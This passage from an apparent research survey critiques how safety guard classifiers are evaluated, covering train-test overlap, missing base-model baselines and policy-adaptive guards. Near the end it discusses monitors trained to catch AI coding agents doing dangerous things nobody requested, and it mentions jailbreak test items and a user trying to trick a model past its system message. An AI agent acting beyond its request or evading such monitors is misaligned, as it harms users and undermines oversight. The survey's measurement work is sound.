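In the table below, "same" means the guard trained on other items from that dataset or from the process that produced it. "Related" means the training data share prompts, a parent dataset or a template with the test set.

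| Test set | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Same | Same | Related |
| Aegis | Same | Same | Same |
| ToxicChat | Related | Same | Same |
| BeaverTails | Related | Same | Same |
| SafeRLHF | Related | Related | Same |
| XSTest, with replies | Related | Related | Same |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Unrelated | Unrelated | Same |
| HarmBench | Unrelated | Unrelated | Not tested |
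| SimpleSafetyTests | Unrelated | Unrelated | Not tested |

The "related" entries are judgements. BeaverTails was developed from HH-RLHF, and SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails, as *ExpGuard* points out. ToxicChat and some of WildGuard's chatbot logs come from the research group LMSYS. Rao and colleagues modelled some of their harmless prompts on the ten categories in XSTest, so XSTest and WildGuardTest are linked whichever one a guard trains on.

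In Liu and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard scores 9 points above GPT-4 on WildGuardTest but 9 points below it on OpenAI's moderation dataset. It also scores 20 points above GPT-4 on HarmBench, which is unrelated to its training data. However, every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so a guard that flags too readily would also score well.

### Splitting GuardReasoner's average

Liu and colleagues weight each benchmark's F1 by its number of items, so their published average can be divided by source. For the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner on prompts, the calculation is:

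same source (ToxicChat, Aegis, WildGuardTest): (2,853 × 78.79 + 359 × 90.18 + 1,756 × 89.17) / 4,968 = 83.3

unrelated (OpenAI moderation, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests): (1,680 × 72.00 + 239 × 91.86 + 100 × 99.50) / 2,019 = 75.7

The table gives the same calculation for two other models and for replies. The column headings refer only to GuardReasoner's training sources. Llama Guard 3's training data are private, so nobody outside Meta can sort the benchmarks by whether they share that model's training sources.

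| Test items | GuardReasoner 8B | GPT-4o, asked to reason | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, same source (4,968) | 83.3 | 77.8 | 62.6 |
| Prompts, unrelated (2,019) | 75.7 | 78.5 | 82.9 |
| Replies, same source (4,789) | 84.1 | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| Replies, related (2,446) | 74.5 | 69.1 | 52.3 |
| Replies, unrelated (602) | 85.5 | 66.0 | 85.1 |

GuardReasoner averages 12.6 points higher on prompts than Llama Guard 3, which started from the same Llama 3.1 8B model. It leads by 20.7 points on same-source prompts but trails by 7.2 on unrelated ones. It also leads GPT-4o by 5.5 points on same-source prompts and trails it by 2.8 on unrelated ones. The source-fitting hypothesis predicts both reversals.

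The results for replies are less clear. GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 almost disappears on unrelated replies, but its lead over GPT-4o grows from 5.9 to 19.5 points. The only unrelated set of replies is HarmBench's, on which GPT-4o did unusually badly (the older GPT-4 scored 78.5).

The reversal on prompts also depends largely on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which supplies 83% of the unrelated prompts and whose labels may follow a different definition of harm. Liu and colleagues had three people review a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors, with the model's explanations in view, and correct the labels they thought were wrong. With the corrected labels, the average scores on unrelated prompts become 85.2 for GuardReasoner, 79.4 for GPT-4o and 81.3 for Llama Guard 3, so GuardReasoner leads again. However, reviewing only one model's errors can only raise that model's score. For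 a fair correction, the reviewers would need to check all three models' errors without knowing which model made them.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment they present as a test of data quantity. They trained on 100,358, 116,746, 124,743 and 127,544 examples. Each of the three smaller numbers equals the full total minus the size of one source, so the experiment appears to leave out one source at a time. For example, removing ToxicChat's 2,801 examples from the full 127,544 leaves 124,743. The scores are average F1 over the six sets of prompts, after supervised fine-tuning.

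| Training data | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Without ToxicChat | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Without Aegis | 78.5 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Without BeaverTails | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

Leaving ToxicChat out of the training data lowered GuardReasoner's average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points. ToxicChat supplies 41% of the test prompts, so if the whole loss came from those prompts, the ToxicChat score fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. GuardReasoner leads GPT-4o by 5.4 points on ToxicChat and would probably have kept most of that lead without the ToxicChat training data, unless gains on other benchmarks offset a larger loss.

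Adding BeaverTails mattered more, raising the average by 2.3 to 2.5 points even though none of the six sets of prompts comes from it. Aegis shares a parent dataset with BeaverTails, but it makes up only 5% of the test prompts, too few to produce that rise alone. Some of what the models learned from BeaverTails therefore carried over to other sources, although the extra practice at writing out reasoning may also have helped. Liu and colleagues never left out WildGuard's data, which make up two thirds of the training set, and they give no scores for the untuned Llama models. Their results therefore cannot show whether training on all four sources raised or lowered performance on the unrelated benchmarks.

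### A base score for the wrong tests

Zheng and colleagues report F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after their training. They gave both versions the same instruction to reason through the safety rules.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.8 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Aegis | 81.9 | 84.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.0 | 92.1 |
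| BeaverTails | 71.7 | 83.2 |
| XSTest, with replies | 37.4 | 81.6 |
| WildGuardTest | not reported | 77.2 |

The average over the first six rows rises from 69.6 to 81.8, and XSTest accounts for 60% of the rise. All six are in-domain tests, so both hypotheses predict an improvement. WildGuardTest, the only test set that RSafe did not train on, is also the only one without a score from before training.

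Zheng and colleagues compare RSafe with other guards on WildGuardTest, where its overall F1 of 77.2 equals that of a Llama Guard model. RSafe scored higher on jailbreaks (66.8 against 60.9) and lower on direct requests (84.5 against 87.2). When RSafe was given WildGuardTest's own list of harm categories, its overall F1 rose to 82.3. The untrained Qwen model might also have improved with that list, so this result does not show what training contributed.

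### Finance, health and law

ExpGuard is a guard model designed to detect requests that hide harm in professional language. One example asks how to obscure high "haircuts", the deductions that lenders make for risk when they value an asset. The developers extracted 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models labelled the results. The same process produced ExpGuardTest, a test set of 2,275 items. Bank employees checked the finance labels with the models' labels on screen, but nobody with equivalent expertise checked the medical or legal ones.

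The developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on this material and general safety data. On ExpGuardTest, the resulting model's F1 was 93.3 on prompts and 92.7 on replies, compared with 84.4 and 77.4 for WildGuard. On public benchmarks the two models scored nearly the same, with 85.7 on prompts and 78.5 on replies for the fine-tuned model and 84.2 and 78.8 for WildGuard. The developers then retrained the model several times, leaving out a different kind of data each time.

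| Left out of training | ExpGuardTest, prompts | Public, prompts | ExpGuardTest, replies | Public, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |
| Finance, health and law | 85.3 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 77.9 |
| Real chatbot conversations | 93.2 | 84.1 | 92.3 | 77.9 |
| Human-written prompts | 93.4 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 73.9 |

When classifying prompts, each kind of training data helped mainly on tests that resembled it. The specialist data added 8 points on ExpGuardTest, nearly all of the model's lead over WildGuard, but only 0.6 on the public benchmarks. The human-written data added 4.4 points on the public benchmarks and nothing on ExpGuardTest. It comes from Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF, and the public benchmarks include the Aegis 2.0 test set and two sets derived from HH-RLHF.

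On replies, however, the guard model still scored 92.0 on ExpGuardTest when trained without any specialist data, 14.6 points above WildGuard. It may have learned to recognise harmful replies in general and applied that ability to finance and medicine. But the same two language models wrote the replies in both the general and the specialist training data, so the guard model may instead have learned how those two models write when they comply and when they refuse.

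### Changing who writes the replies

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an early model that often complies with harmful requests, wrote the compliant replies in ExpGuard's training data. In a further experiment, ExpGuard's developers replaced it with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a larger and more capable model, kept the same proportions of safe and unsafe labels, and retrained the guard. The table shows F1 on replies.

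| Test set | 7B writer | 24B writer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuardTest | 92.7 | 94.5 | +1.8 |
| BeaverTails | 81.8 | 78.5 | −3.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.1 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 | −12.2 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.2 | −2.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.3 | 75.0 | −3.3 |
| Average of the five public sets | 78.5 | 74.3 | −4.2 |

*ExpGuard* calls the loss on public benchmarks slight, but the average score on those benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across three runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation on ExpGuardTest was 1.0 points, so the gain there is less certain than the loss on public benchmarks. The developers attribute the loss to style. Older or smaller models wrote many of the replies in public benchmarks, and the 7B writer's replies probably resemble those more closely. The developers kept the 7B writer for the released model.

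If that explanation is right, the drop is evidence of source-fitting. A reply that helps someone commit fraud is harmful whichever model wrote it, so a guard that had learned only what makes a reply harmful should do at least as well after training on clearer examples. The drop suggests that part of the guard's score on public benchmarks came from matching the style of its training replies. The largest drop fits this account, because *ExpGuard* cites the Aegis 2.0 paper as a precedent for choosing such a writer, so the two sets of replies may look alike.

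Style may not be the whole explanation, though. A more capable writer gives fuller and more competent help, and a guard trained on its replies may learn a stricter idea of harm, treating vague or clumsy harmful replies as safe. The developers also discarded refusals, and the larger model may have refused different requests, which would change the mix of topics. A new classification threshold might also recover some of the loss. Style also does not easily explain the gain on ExpGuardTest. If the 7B model wrote that test's replies, as the construction process implies, training on another writer's style should have lowered the score. The developers suggest that the larger model's replies teach more about specialist harms.

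Having the 24B model reword the existing replies without changing their content would separate the effect of style from the effect of content. If style doesn't matter, a guard trained on the reworded replies should score at least as well on public benchmarks as one trained on the originals.

### Newly written prompts and newly assembled benchmarks

A developer can avoid shared sources by writing new test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that guards were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks, by 6.5 points (Granite Guardian) to 57.2 points (Qwen3Guard-8B). Overfitting can contribute to such a gap, but so can harder prompts, which may be difficult even for a classifier that has never seen the public ones, and a different balance of classes. In Young's test, 93% of the new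 prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. With that difference alone, the accuracy of a guard that catches 70% of harmful prompts and passes 98% of safe ones would fall from 81% to 72%.

Testing an untuned model on both sets would roughly measure how much harder the new prompts are. If that model lost 30 points and the guard lost 57, fine-tuning could explain at most about half of the guard's loss, assuming the untuned model had not seen the public benchmarks in pretraining.

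Benchmarks that outsiders assemble from public data can reintroduce overlap with the guards' training data. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 items. Its BeaverTails portion began with 27,186 rows, the same number that GuardReasoner trained on, so it is probably the same split. BeaverTails is also the benchmark's only source of items about suicide and self-harm. GuardReasoner's 3-billion-parameter version caught 92% of these, but ShieldGemma caught 96%, so any training on these rows gave GuardReasoner no visible advantage.

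That GuardReasoner model caught only 51% of unsafe items over the whole benchmark. About 85% of the benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web sentences labelled by an automated toxicity scorer, and GuardReasoner caught 19% of the items in the profanity category. Much of the shortfall could come from a disagreement about whether swearing is unsafe.

### What a held-out claim requires

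A developer who claims that a guard works on unfamiliar material has to list its training sources and the datasets those sources were built from. If the list leaves out those earlier datasets, SafeRLHF looks independent of BeaverTails. If the guard was fine-tuned from another guard, the list also has to include that guard's training sources.

The developer then has to search for duplicates. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did this for a Polish safety classifier and found 899 of the 900 rows of a public benchmark, PL-Guard, in their training data. They had added its test split to the training pool as an ordinary source. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text was 0.997 on PL-Guard, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on four other public benchmarks from which they had removed matching rows. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because those benchmarks test different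 things, but Górski and colleagues were right to exclude the PL-Guard score.

Exact matching misses reworded prompts. Górski and colleagues removed 149 rows from a cyberbullying benchmark because they matched the training data. They called their result on the remaining rows "zero-shot", although they had trained on other items from the same corpus. They acknowledge that their check could have missed near-duplicates.

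Looser checks also have limits. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared sequences of ten or more words between a guard's training data and its tests, and took this as a sign of generalisation. But two prompts from one template may share no ten-word sequence. Comparing numerical representations of meaning can find such pairs, and *ExpGuard* used this method to find near-duplicates of 18.6% of its data in BeaverTails and 5.1% in WildGuard's data. *StepGuard* (2026), on a guard for AI agents, used a similar method and cautions that similarity alone cannot show whether the overlap affected the scores. Removing the similar training items and retraining would show whether it did.

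The last requirement is a base score on the same held-out items, measured under the same conditions. A figure copied from another paper is not enough, because published scores for the same model can differ widely. GPT-4o's F1 on ToxicChat is 64.5 in Liu and colleagues' comparison and 22.6 in Zheng and colleagues', so a guard's measured difference from GPT-4o could shift by about 40 points depending on which figure its developer used. Some of the gap between the two scores may come from how each team handled refusals. GPT-4o refused 37% of Liu and colleagues' requests, and they counted every refusal as a verdict of "harmful".

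## Guard models trained under one policy or many

Another kind of held-out test keeps the content the same but changes the policy that defines "unsafe". A guard that has only memorised what its training policy banned will misclassify content whose label has changed. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on image guards in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* and also scored the base model.

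### Five policies for the same images

SafeEditBench is a set of about 60 pairs of nearly identical images. One image in each pair is a harmful image from the test set of LlavaGuard, an earlier family of image guards. The other is a copy in which an image editor removed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Gemini wrote five policies of increasing strictness, and people labelled every image under each one. L1 permits everything in the set. L2 bans gore and the promotion of self-harm but allows sexual content, and L3 resembles the rules of a mainstream social network. L4 resembles the code of an authoritarian state and bans displays of extreme wealth. L5 is the policy of an imaginary theocracy and treats any picture of a kiss as unsafe. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

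Piao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on one level at a time and tested it on all five. They used supervised fine-tuning for some versions and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, for others. The scores are F1, except under L1, where they are the share of images the model correctly passed.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
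| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

After supervised training on L1, the model answered "safe" to every image under every policy. If every L1 training label is "safe", a model can reach zero loss by always giving that answer, whatever the image or policy. The collapse would then show the effect of training on a single label, and would be weak evidence about fine-tuning on mixed labels.

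Training on L4 or L5 did much less damage. Supervised training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered the average of the other four by 0.6. Piao and colleagues call its losses on L1 and L2 severe, but the L1 loss is about eight images and the L2 loss is 1.4 points. Supervised training on L4 lowered the L5 score by 12 points and raised the L1 score by 15, as one would expect if the model had become more lenient under every policy.

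The base model wasn't following the policies well either. It flagged more than half of the images under L1, which permits them all. On L5 it scored 70.3, less than the roughly 74 it would have scored by flagging every image. Only the version with supervised training on L5 beat that figure.

### QwenGuard-7B before and after

QwenGuard-7B is a released guard model from the LlavaGuard family, made by supervised fine-tuning. Piao and colleagues compared it with the base model and with a version they trained by reinforcement learning on the same data.

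| Test | Base model | QwenGuard-7B | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own benchmark | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| SafeEditBench, all five policies | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General visual questions | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

(The published SafeEditBench averages don't match the means of the five published levels, which are 49.3, 36.1 and 46.9, but the order is the same.)

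QwenGuard gained 27.5 points on its own benchmark and 1.9 on UnsafeBench, a held-out set covering nine kinds of harm. The small gain on UnsafeBench combines large gains in some categories with large losses in others. F1 rose by 27 points on shocking images and 16 on sexual ones, but fell by 19 on violence, 19 on spam and more than 10 on illegal activity, deception and politics. QwenGuard also became less responsive to a permissive policy, passing only 16% of the images under L1.

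Part of the drop on general questions comes from answering in the wrong format. On BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, the score fell from 54.7 to 12.1, which is worse than guessing. In one example, QwenGuard was asked how many cars were coming and told to answer with only a letter. It replied with a safety assessment of the street, though it may still be able to count cars.

Reinforcement learning on the same data kept the general scores level and gained more on UnsafeBench than on LlavaGuard's own benchmark, but the score for handling changed policies fell by 3 points. The resulting model also learned the training source less thoroughly, reaching 71.8 against QwenGuard's 84.6. A fairer comparison would stop supervised training when it also reaches 71.8, then measure transfer.

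### Why reinforcement learning might overwrite less

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards an answer that somebody else wrote. Piao and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works with the model's own answers:

1. The model writes several answers to the same image and policy.
2. Each answer earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
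4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that image.

Supervised training also has the most effect on items where the model firmly disagrees with the labels, while GRPO mainly settles cases where the model was undecided. If the model gives the correct one-word verdict with probability q, supervised training pushes the log-odds in proportion to the error, 1 − q. Under GRPO with large groups, the average push is √(q(1 − q)). The two are equal when q is 0.5, but when q is 0.01, the supervised push is 0.99 and the GRPO push is about 0.10.

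This would explain why reinforcement learning disturbs the model less but can also teach it less. On L1, always answering "safe" earns the highest possible reward and gives the lowest supervised loss, yet reinforcement learning raised the share of images passed only from 47.5% to 50%. With longer training, that model might have collapsed too.

Piao and colleagues suggest a second reason: outside demonstrations differ from what the model would write itself, so fitting them may distort its internal representations. They don't test this directly, but another of their experiments shows that supervised training doesn't always narrow a model. They fine-tuned the same base model on captions for about 100,000 internet images, with no safe or unsafe labels. Qwen2.5-VL wrote the captions, usually toning down harmful details, and a more permissive model put those details back. F1 on UnsafeBench rose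 from 41.7 to 67.0, higher than reinforcement learning on labels had achieved, while general performance fell by 3.6 points. Without the restored details, F1 reached only 53.2, so the content of the training text may matter as much as the training method.

### Many datasets as one yes-or-no question

A developer can also train on many sources and write each one's policy into the prompt. Edman and colleagues wrote out each hate-speech dataset's question but left out the definitions. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Shieldstral*, a 3-billion-parameter guard built on Ministral-3B. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The guard computes its score from the logits of "yes" and "no", using the formula given earlier for "safe" and "unsafe".

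This format lets datasets with different labels share one training set. A dataset with a single toxicity flag yields one question about toxicity, and one with twenty categories yields twenty questions. The instruction sets a strict standard for jailbreak datasets and a lenient one for datasets about reply quality. Calvi and colleagues assembled 54.1 million examples, 45.2 million of them from public text datasets.

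They also built contrasting examples in two ways:

- **One text, two questions.** A text that promotes violence appears with a question about violence, labelled "yes", and with a question about some other harm that it doesn't contain, labelled "no".
- **Rewritten texts.** A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it falls into one category but not a closely related one, and writes a question about each. This produced 4.4 million examples.

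If a text appears equally often with "yes" and "no", the text alone doesn't predict the label. A model that only detects general harmfulness can do no better than a score of 0.5 on such examples. To lower the loss further, it has to use the question.

However, the instructions may reintroduce a shortcut. Each dataset has its own pool of instruction wordings, so a model can use the wording to identify the source and how often its answer is "yes". This doesn't help when an operator writes a new instruction.

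### Shieldstral on new categories

To test adaptability, Calvi and colleagues wrote a new taxonomy of 52 categories. Each test question comes with one text that matches it and one that contains a related harm, such as kidnapping when the question is about physical violence. The table shows results on the validation set. The last column is an estimate from the published figures.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
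|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B, no safety training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Trained on public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 68 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 72 |
| Final merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 86 |

Calvi and colleagues present the rise in F1 from 0 to 61.1 as generalisation to unseen policies, but that explains only part of it. The base model never answered "yes", so its F1 would be zero however well it ranked the texts. Its accuracy of 37.8% implies that the right answer is "yes" for 62.2% of the items. Always answering "yes" would therefore give an F1 of 76.7, well above that of the model trained on public data, even though that model distinguishes the two classes much better.

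The generated examples added 23 points of F1 but only about 4 of balanced accuracy, so they mostly made the model answer "yes" more often. Merging improved balanced accuracy more. It combined the weights of both trained models with a small share of the ordinary instruction-following Ministral's. One of the trained models said "yes" too rarely and the other too often, so merging may have helped partly by improving the threshold. AUROCs would show how much the ranking improved.

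On the final test set, generated by different language models, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times larger and reasons before it answers. All twelve broad classes in the test correspond to something in the training taxonomy, and the new categories differ mainly in wording and boundaries. For instance, the training taxonomy separates "guns and illegal weapons" from "indiscriminate weapons", while the test taxonomy separates "conventional weapons" from "WMDs". The result is therefore good evidence that Shieldstral can follow a redrawn boundary, but only weak evidence that it could enforce a rule about an unfamiliar harm.

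Shieldstral's average F1 of 84.9 on ordinary text benchmarks is harder to interpret. Calvi and colleagues kept the test items out of training, but the training data may have included other items from the same sources.

### One image under opposite policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used different policies for training and testing in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, covers seven kinds of risk in settings such as a family platform, a medical reference site and a games community. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or has a medical context, and Song and colleagues kept the majority answer. A written rule for each policy then turned those facts into a label. Of the 265 images, 262 are unsafe under some prompts and safe under others.

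Half of the 2,000 test items use 16 policies that also appear in training, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. Both halves have equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, and none of the test images appear in training. Besides accuracy and F1, Song and colleagues report a paired score for images whose correct label reverses when the policy changes. A model earns credit only if it labels the image correctly under both policies, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero.

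The guards start from Qwen2.5-VL. Training has two stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, with the order and names of the policies shuffled. The second stage uses 1,908 pairs of prompts, each showing one image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. The main addition to the loss is

pair loss = max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

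where each score measures how strongly the model favours "unsafe" and m is the gap it must reach. Anything that the image adds to both scores cancels in the subtraction. The model can therefore reduce this term only by responding to the policy.

| Model | Accuracy: training policies | Accuracy: held-out policies | F1: training policies | F1: held-out policies | Paired score: training policies | Paired score: held-out policies |
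|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 51.7 | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untuned | 70.1 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

The 7B guard gained 32 points of accuracy on the training policies and 19 on the held-out ones, so about 60% of the improvement carried over. For the 3B guard, about a quarter carried over. Its accuracy and paired score both rose on the held-out policies, and its F1 there fell below the base model's only because the base model flagged so readily.

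Both Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators did better on the held-out policies than on the others, so the held-out half was not simply harder. Gemini was also more accurate than the 7B guard on the held-out policies, though the guard more often changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The guard's higher average over the whole benchmark depends on its results on the policies it had trained on.

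Training on the paired prompts improved the 7B model only when it included the pair loss. After the first stage, the model's average F1 over the two halves was 72.9. Further training on the paired prompts lowered this to 59.2 without the pair loss and raised it to 76.9 with the loss. Most of the improvement was on the held-out policies, where F1 rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

The 7B guard also improved on benchmarks from other teams, scoring 64.1 on UnsafeBench and 61.7 on SafeEditBench, against 41.7 and 48.7 for its base model. Piao and colleagues' reinforcement-trained guard had reached 62.4 and 45.6. Labelled pairs can therefore teach a model to follow unfamiliar policies without reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a version that wrote out its reasoning, and its average F1 was only 64.6. But that version also differed from the final guard in its output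 and first-stage training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard beside its base models

In October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models that take a policy as input and reason about it before giving a verdict. Both are further-trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models. In the technical report *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI gives scores for the guards and their base models.

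| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |

The first column comes from an internal test that counts a text as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy in the prompt. The gains there are 11.5 and 13.8 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 on the public sets, but this measure magnifies small improvements. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, a rise in single-policy accuracy from about 80% to 86% would be enough to raise the score from 32.5% to 46.3%.

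All the scores rise, as the portable-harm hypothesis predicts for held-out tests. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded the two public sources from training, so these may not be held-out tests. It also created the 2022 moderation set and tested the models on it with its own internal policies, so the guards may have learned OpenAI's conventions from other data. ToxicChat is better evidence because another group labelled it, but it has been public since 2023 and could have been in the training data.

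The training left general knowledge almost unchanged. On a test of school and university subjects in 14 languages, at the highest reasoning setting, the larger model went from 81.3 to 80.9 and the smaller one from 75.7 to 76.8. Some instruction-following got worse. When a user tried to trick the larger model into writing a phrase its system message had forbidden, it resisted 81% of the time, down from 91%.

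OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but Alderete and colleagues report a similar case, in which their small encoder beat a prompted 8B model on the encoder's own dataset. Such dedicated classifiers may need new labels whenever the policy changes.

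### Two guards under Bluesky's policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tests two guards under Bluesky's rules, which were not designed for either of them. The researchers labelled the benchmark's 4,000 Bluesky posts, many of which include images. A quarter of the posts are a random sample, of which only 2.7% are unsafe. Another quarter had escaped moderation but closely resemble posts that Bluesky had moderated, and 35% of these are unsafe. The benchmark also includes a group of harmless posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts.

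The table gives percentages, apart from the two F1 columns. The false alarm rates on random posts are estimates from the published flagging rates.

| Model and policy | Random: unsafe posts caught | Random: false alarms | Random: F1 | Similar to moderated posts: F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 42 | 11 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 15.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 4.5 |
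| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 83 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 96 | 33 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 7.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky's policy | 88 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 4 improved when the prompt contained Bluesky's policy instead of its own, so the prompt affected its classifications. It still caught fewer of the unsafe posts in the random sample than Llama 4 Scout and raised slightly more false alarms. Changing its threshold could not close that gap, because a stricter threshold would add false alarms and a looser one would miss more unsafe posts. The random sample contains fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but Llama Guard 4 also had a lower F1 on the posts that resembled moderated ones.

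Shieldstral failed in the opposite way, catching nearly all the harmful posts but also flagging a third of the harmless random ones. Some of these false alarms may come from how the researchers used it. For each post, they asked a separate question about each of ten types of violation, and they flagged the post if any score passed 0.5. If each question had a false alarm rate of 4% and the errors were independent, the ten together would wrongly flag 34% of harmless posts. Higher thresholds might therefore remove many of the false alarms.

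Like the Llama pair, the Shieldstral pair is not a strict before-and-after comparison. The study uses Mistral Small 3.2 as the base model, but Shieldstral was not built on that model, which has 24 billion parameters, eight times as many as Shieldstral. The results do show that an operator with Bluesky's policy would do better with the general models than with these guards at their default settings. To find out what fine-tuning did to Shieldstral, someone would have to ask the instruction-following version of Ministral-3B the same ten questions and compare how the two models rank the posts.

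## Classifiers trained on one kind of harm and tested on another

A benchmark can come from an unfamiliar source and still contain the kinds of harm that a classifier was trained on. A harder test is to train the classifier on one kind of harm and test it on another. Martin and Roger did this with the Qwen3 models and found that training them on cyberattacks also made them better at spotting misbehaviour by AI agents.

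### From cyberattacks to misbehaving agents

A language model wrote the main training set, which has about 50,000 conversations about computer security, each with one request and one reply. A conversation counts as harmful if the user wants help with something like hacking, fraud or stalking. In the harmless ones, the user is studying security, defending a system or testing one with permission. Each of ten invented users appears in both harmful and harmless situations. Neither the subject nor the user's background reveals the label, whereas most datasets in Fomin's collection were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A second set of 50,000 conversations concerns chemical weapons. As a control, Martin and Roger used 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative.

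They used LoRA to train a separate model on each set. The prompt contains the criteria and the text, and the model answers 1 or 0. The test uses records of AI agents working on coding tasks. In some records the agent does only what the user asked, and in others it also does something dangerous that nobody requested. Unlike in training, the wrongdoer is the AI rather than the user, and the prompt asks a different question.

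For comparison, Martin and Roger trained a model directly on agent records from two other sets of tasks. Cyber training gave 75% as much improvement as this direct training. Using the learning rate that worked best for the agent-trained model lowers this figure, while using a cyber set more than ten times larger than the roughly 3,000 agent records available for training raises it.

Cyber training gave the largest gain of the outside sets, and not all of the others recovered much of the improvement. If training had only improved the classifier's general idea of harm, the chemical conversations should have helped about as much as the cyber ones. The difference suggests that training on material about computers also helped.

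Cyber data also helped when some agent data was available. Martin and Roger kept a fixed set of agent records and added increasing numbers of cyber conversations, each with its own question. Performance on held-out agent records was still improving when there were 14 cyber conversations for every agent record. Adding film reviews instead, in the same proportion, would show how much of the improvement came from learning about harm and how much from extra practice at classification.

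Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the classification prompt or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0, so the gains did not depend on the exact wording. The trained model also answered more consistently across the two formats than the untrained model did.

### What film reviews can teach

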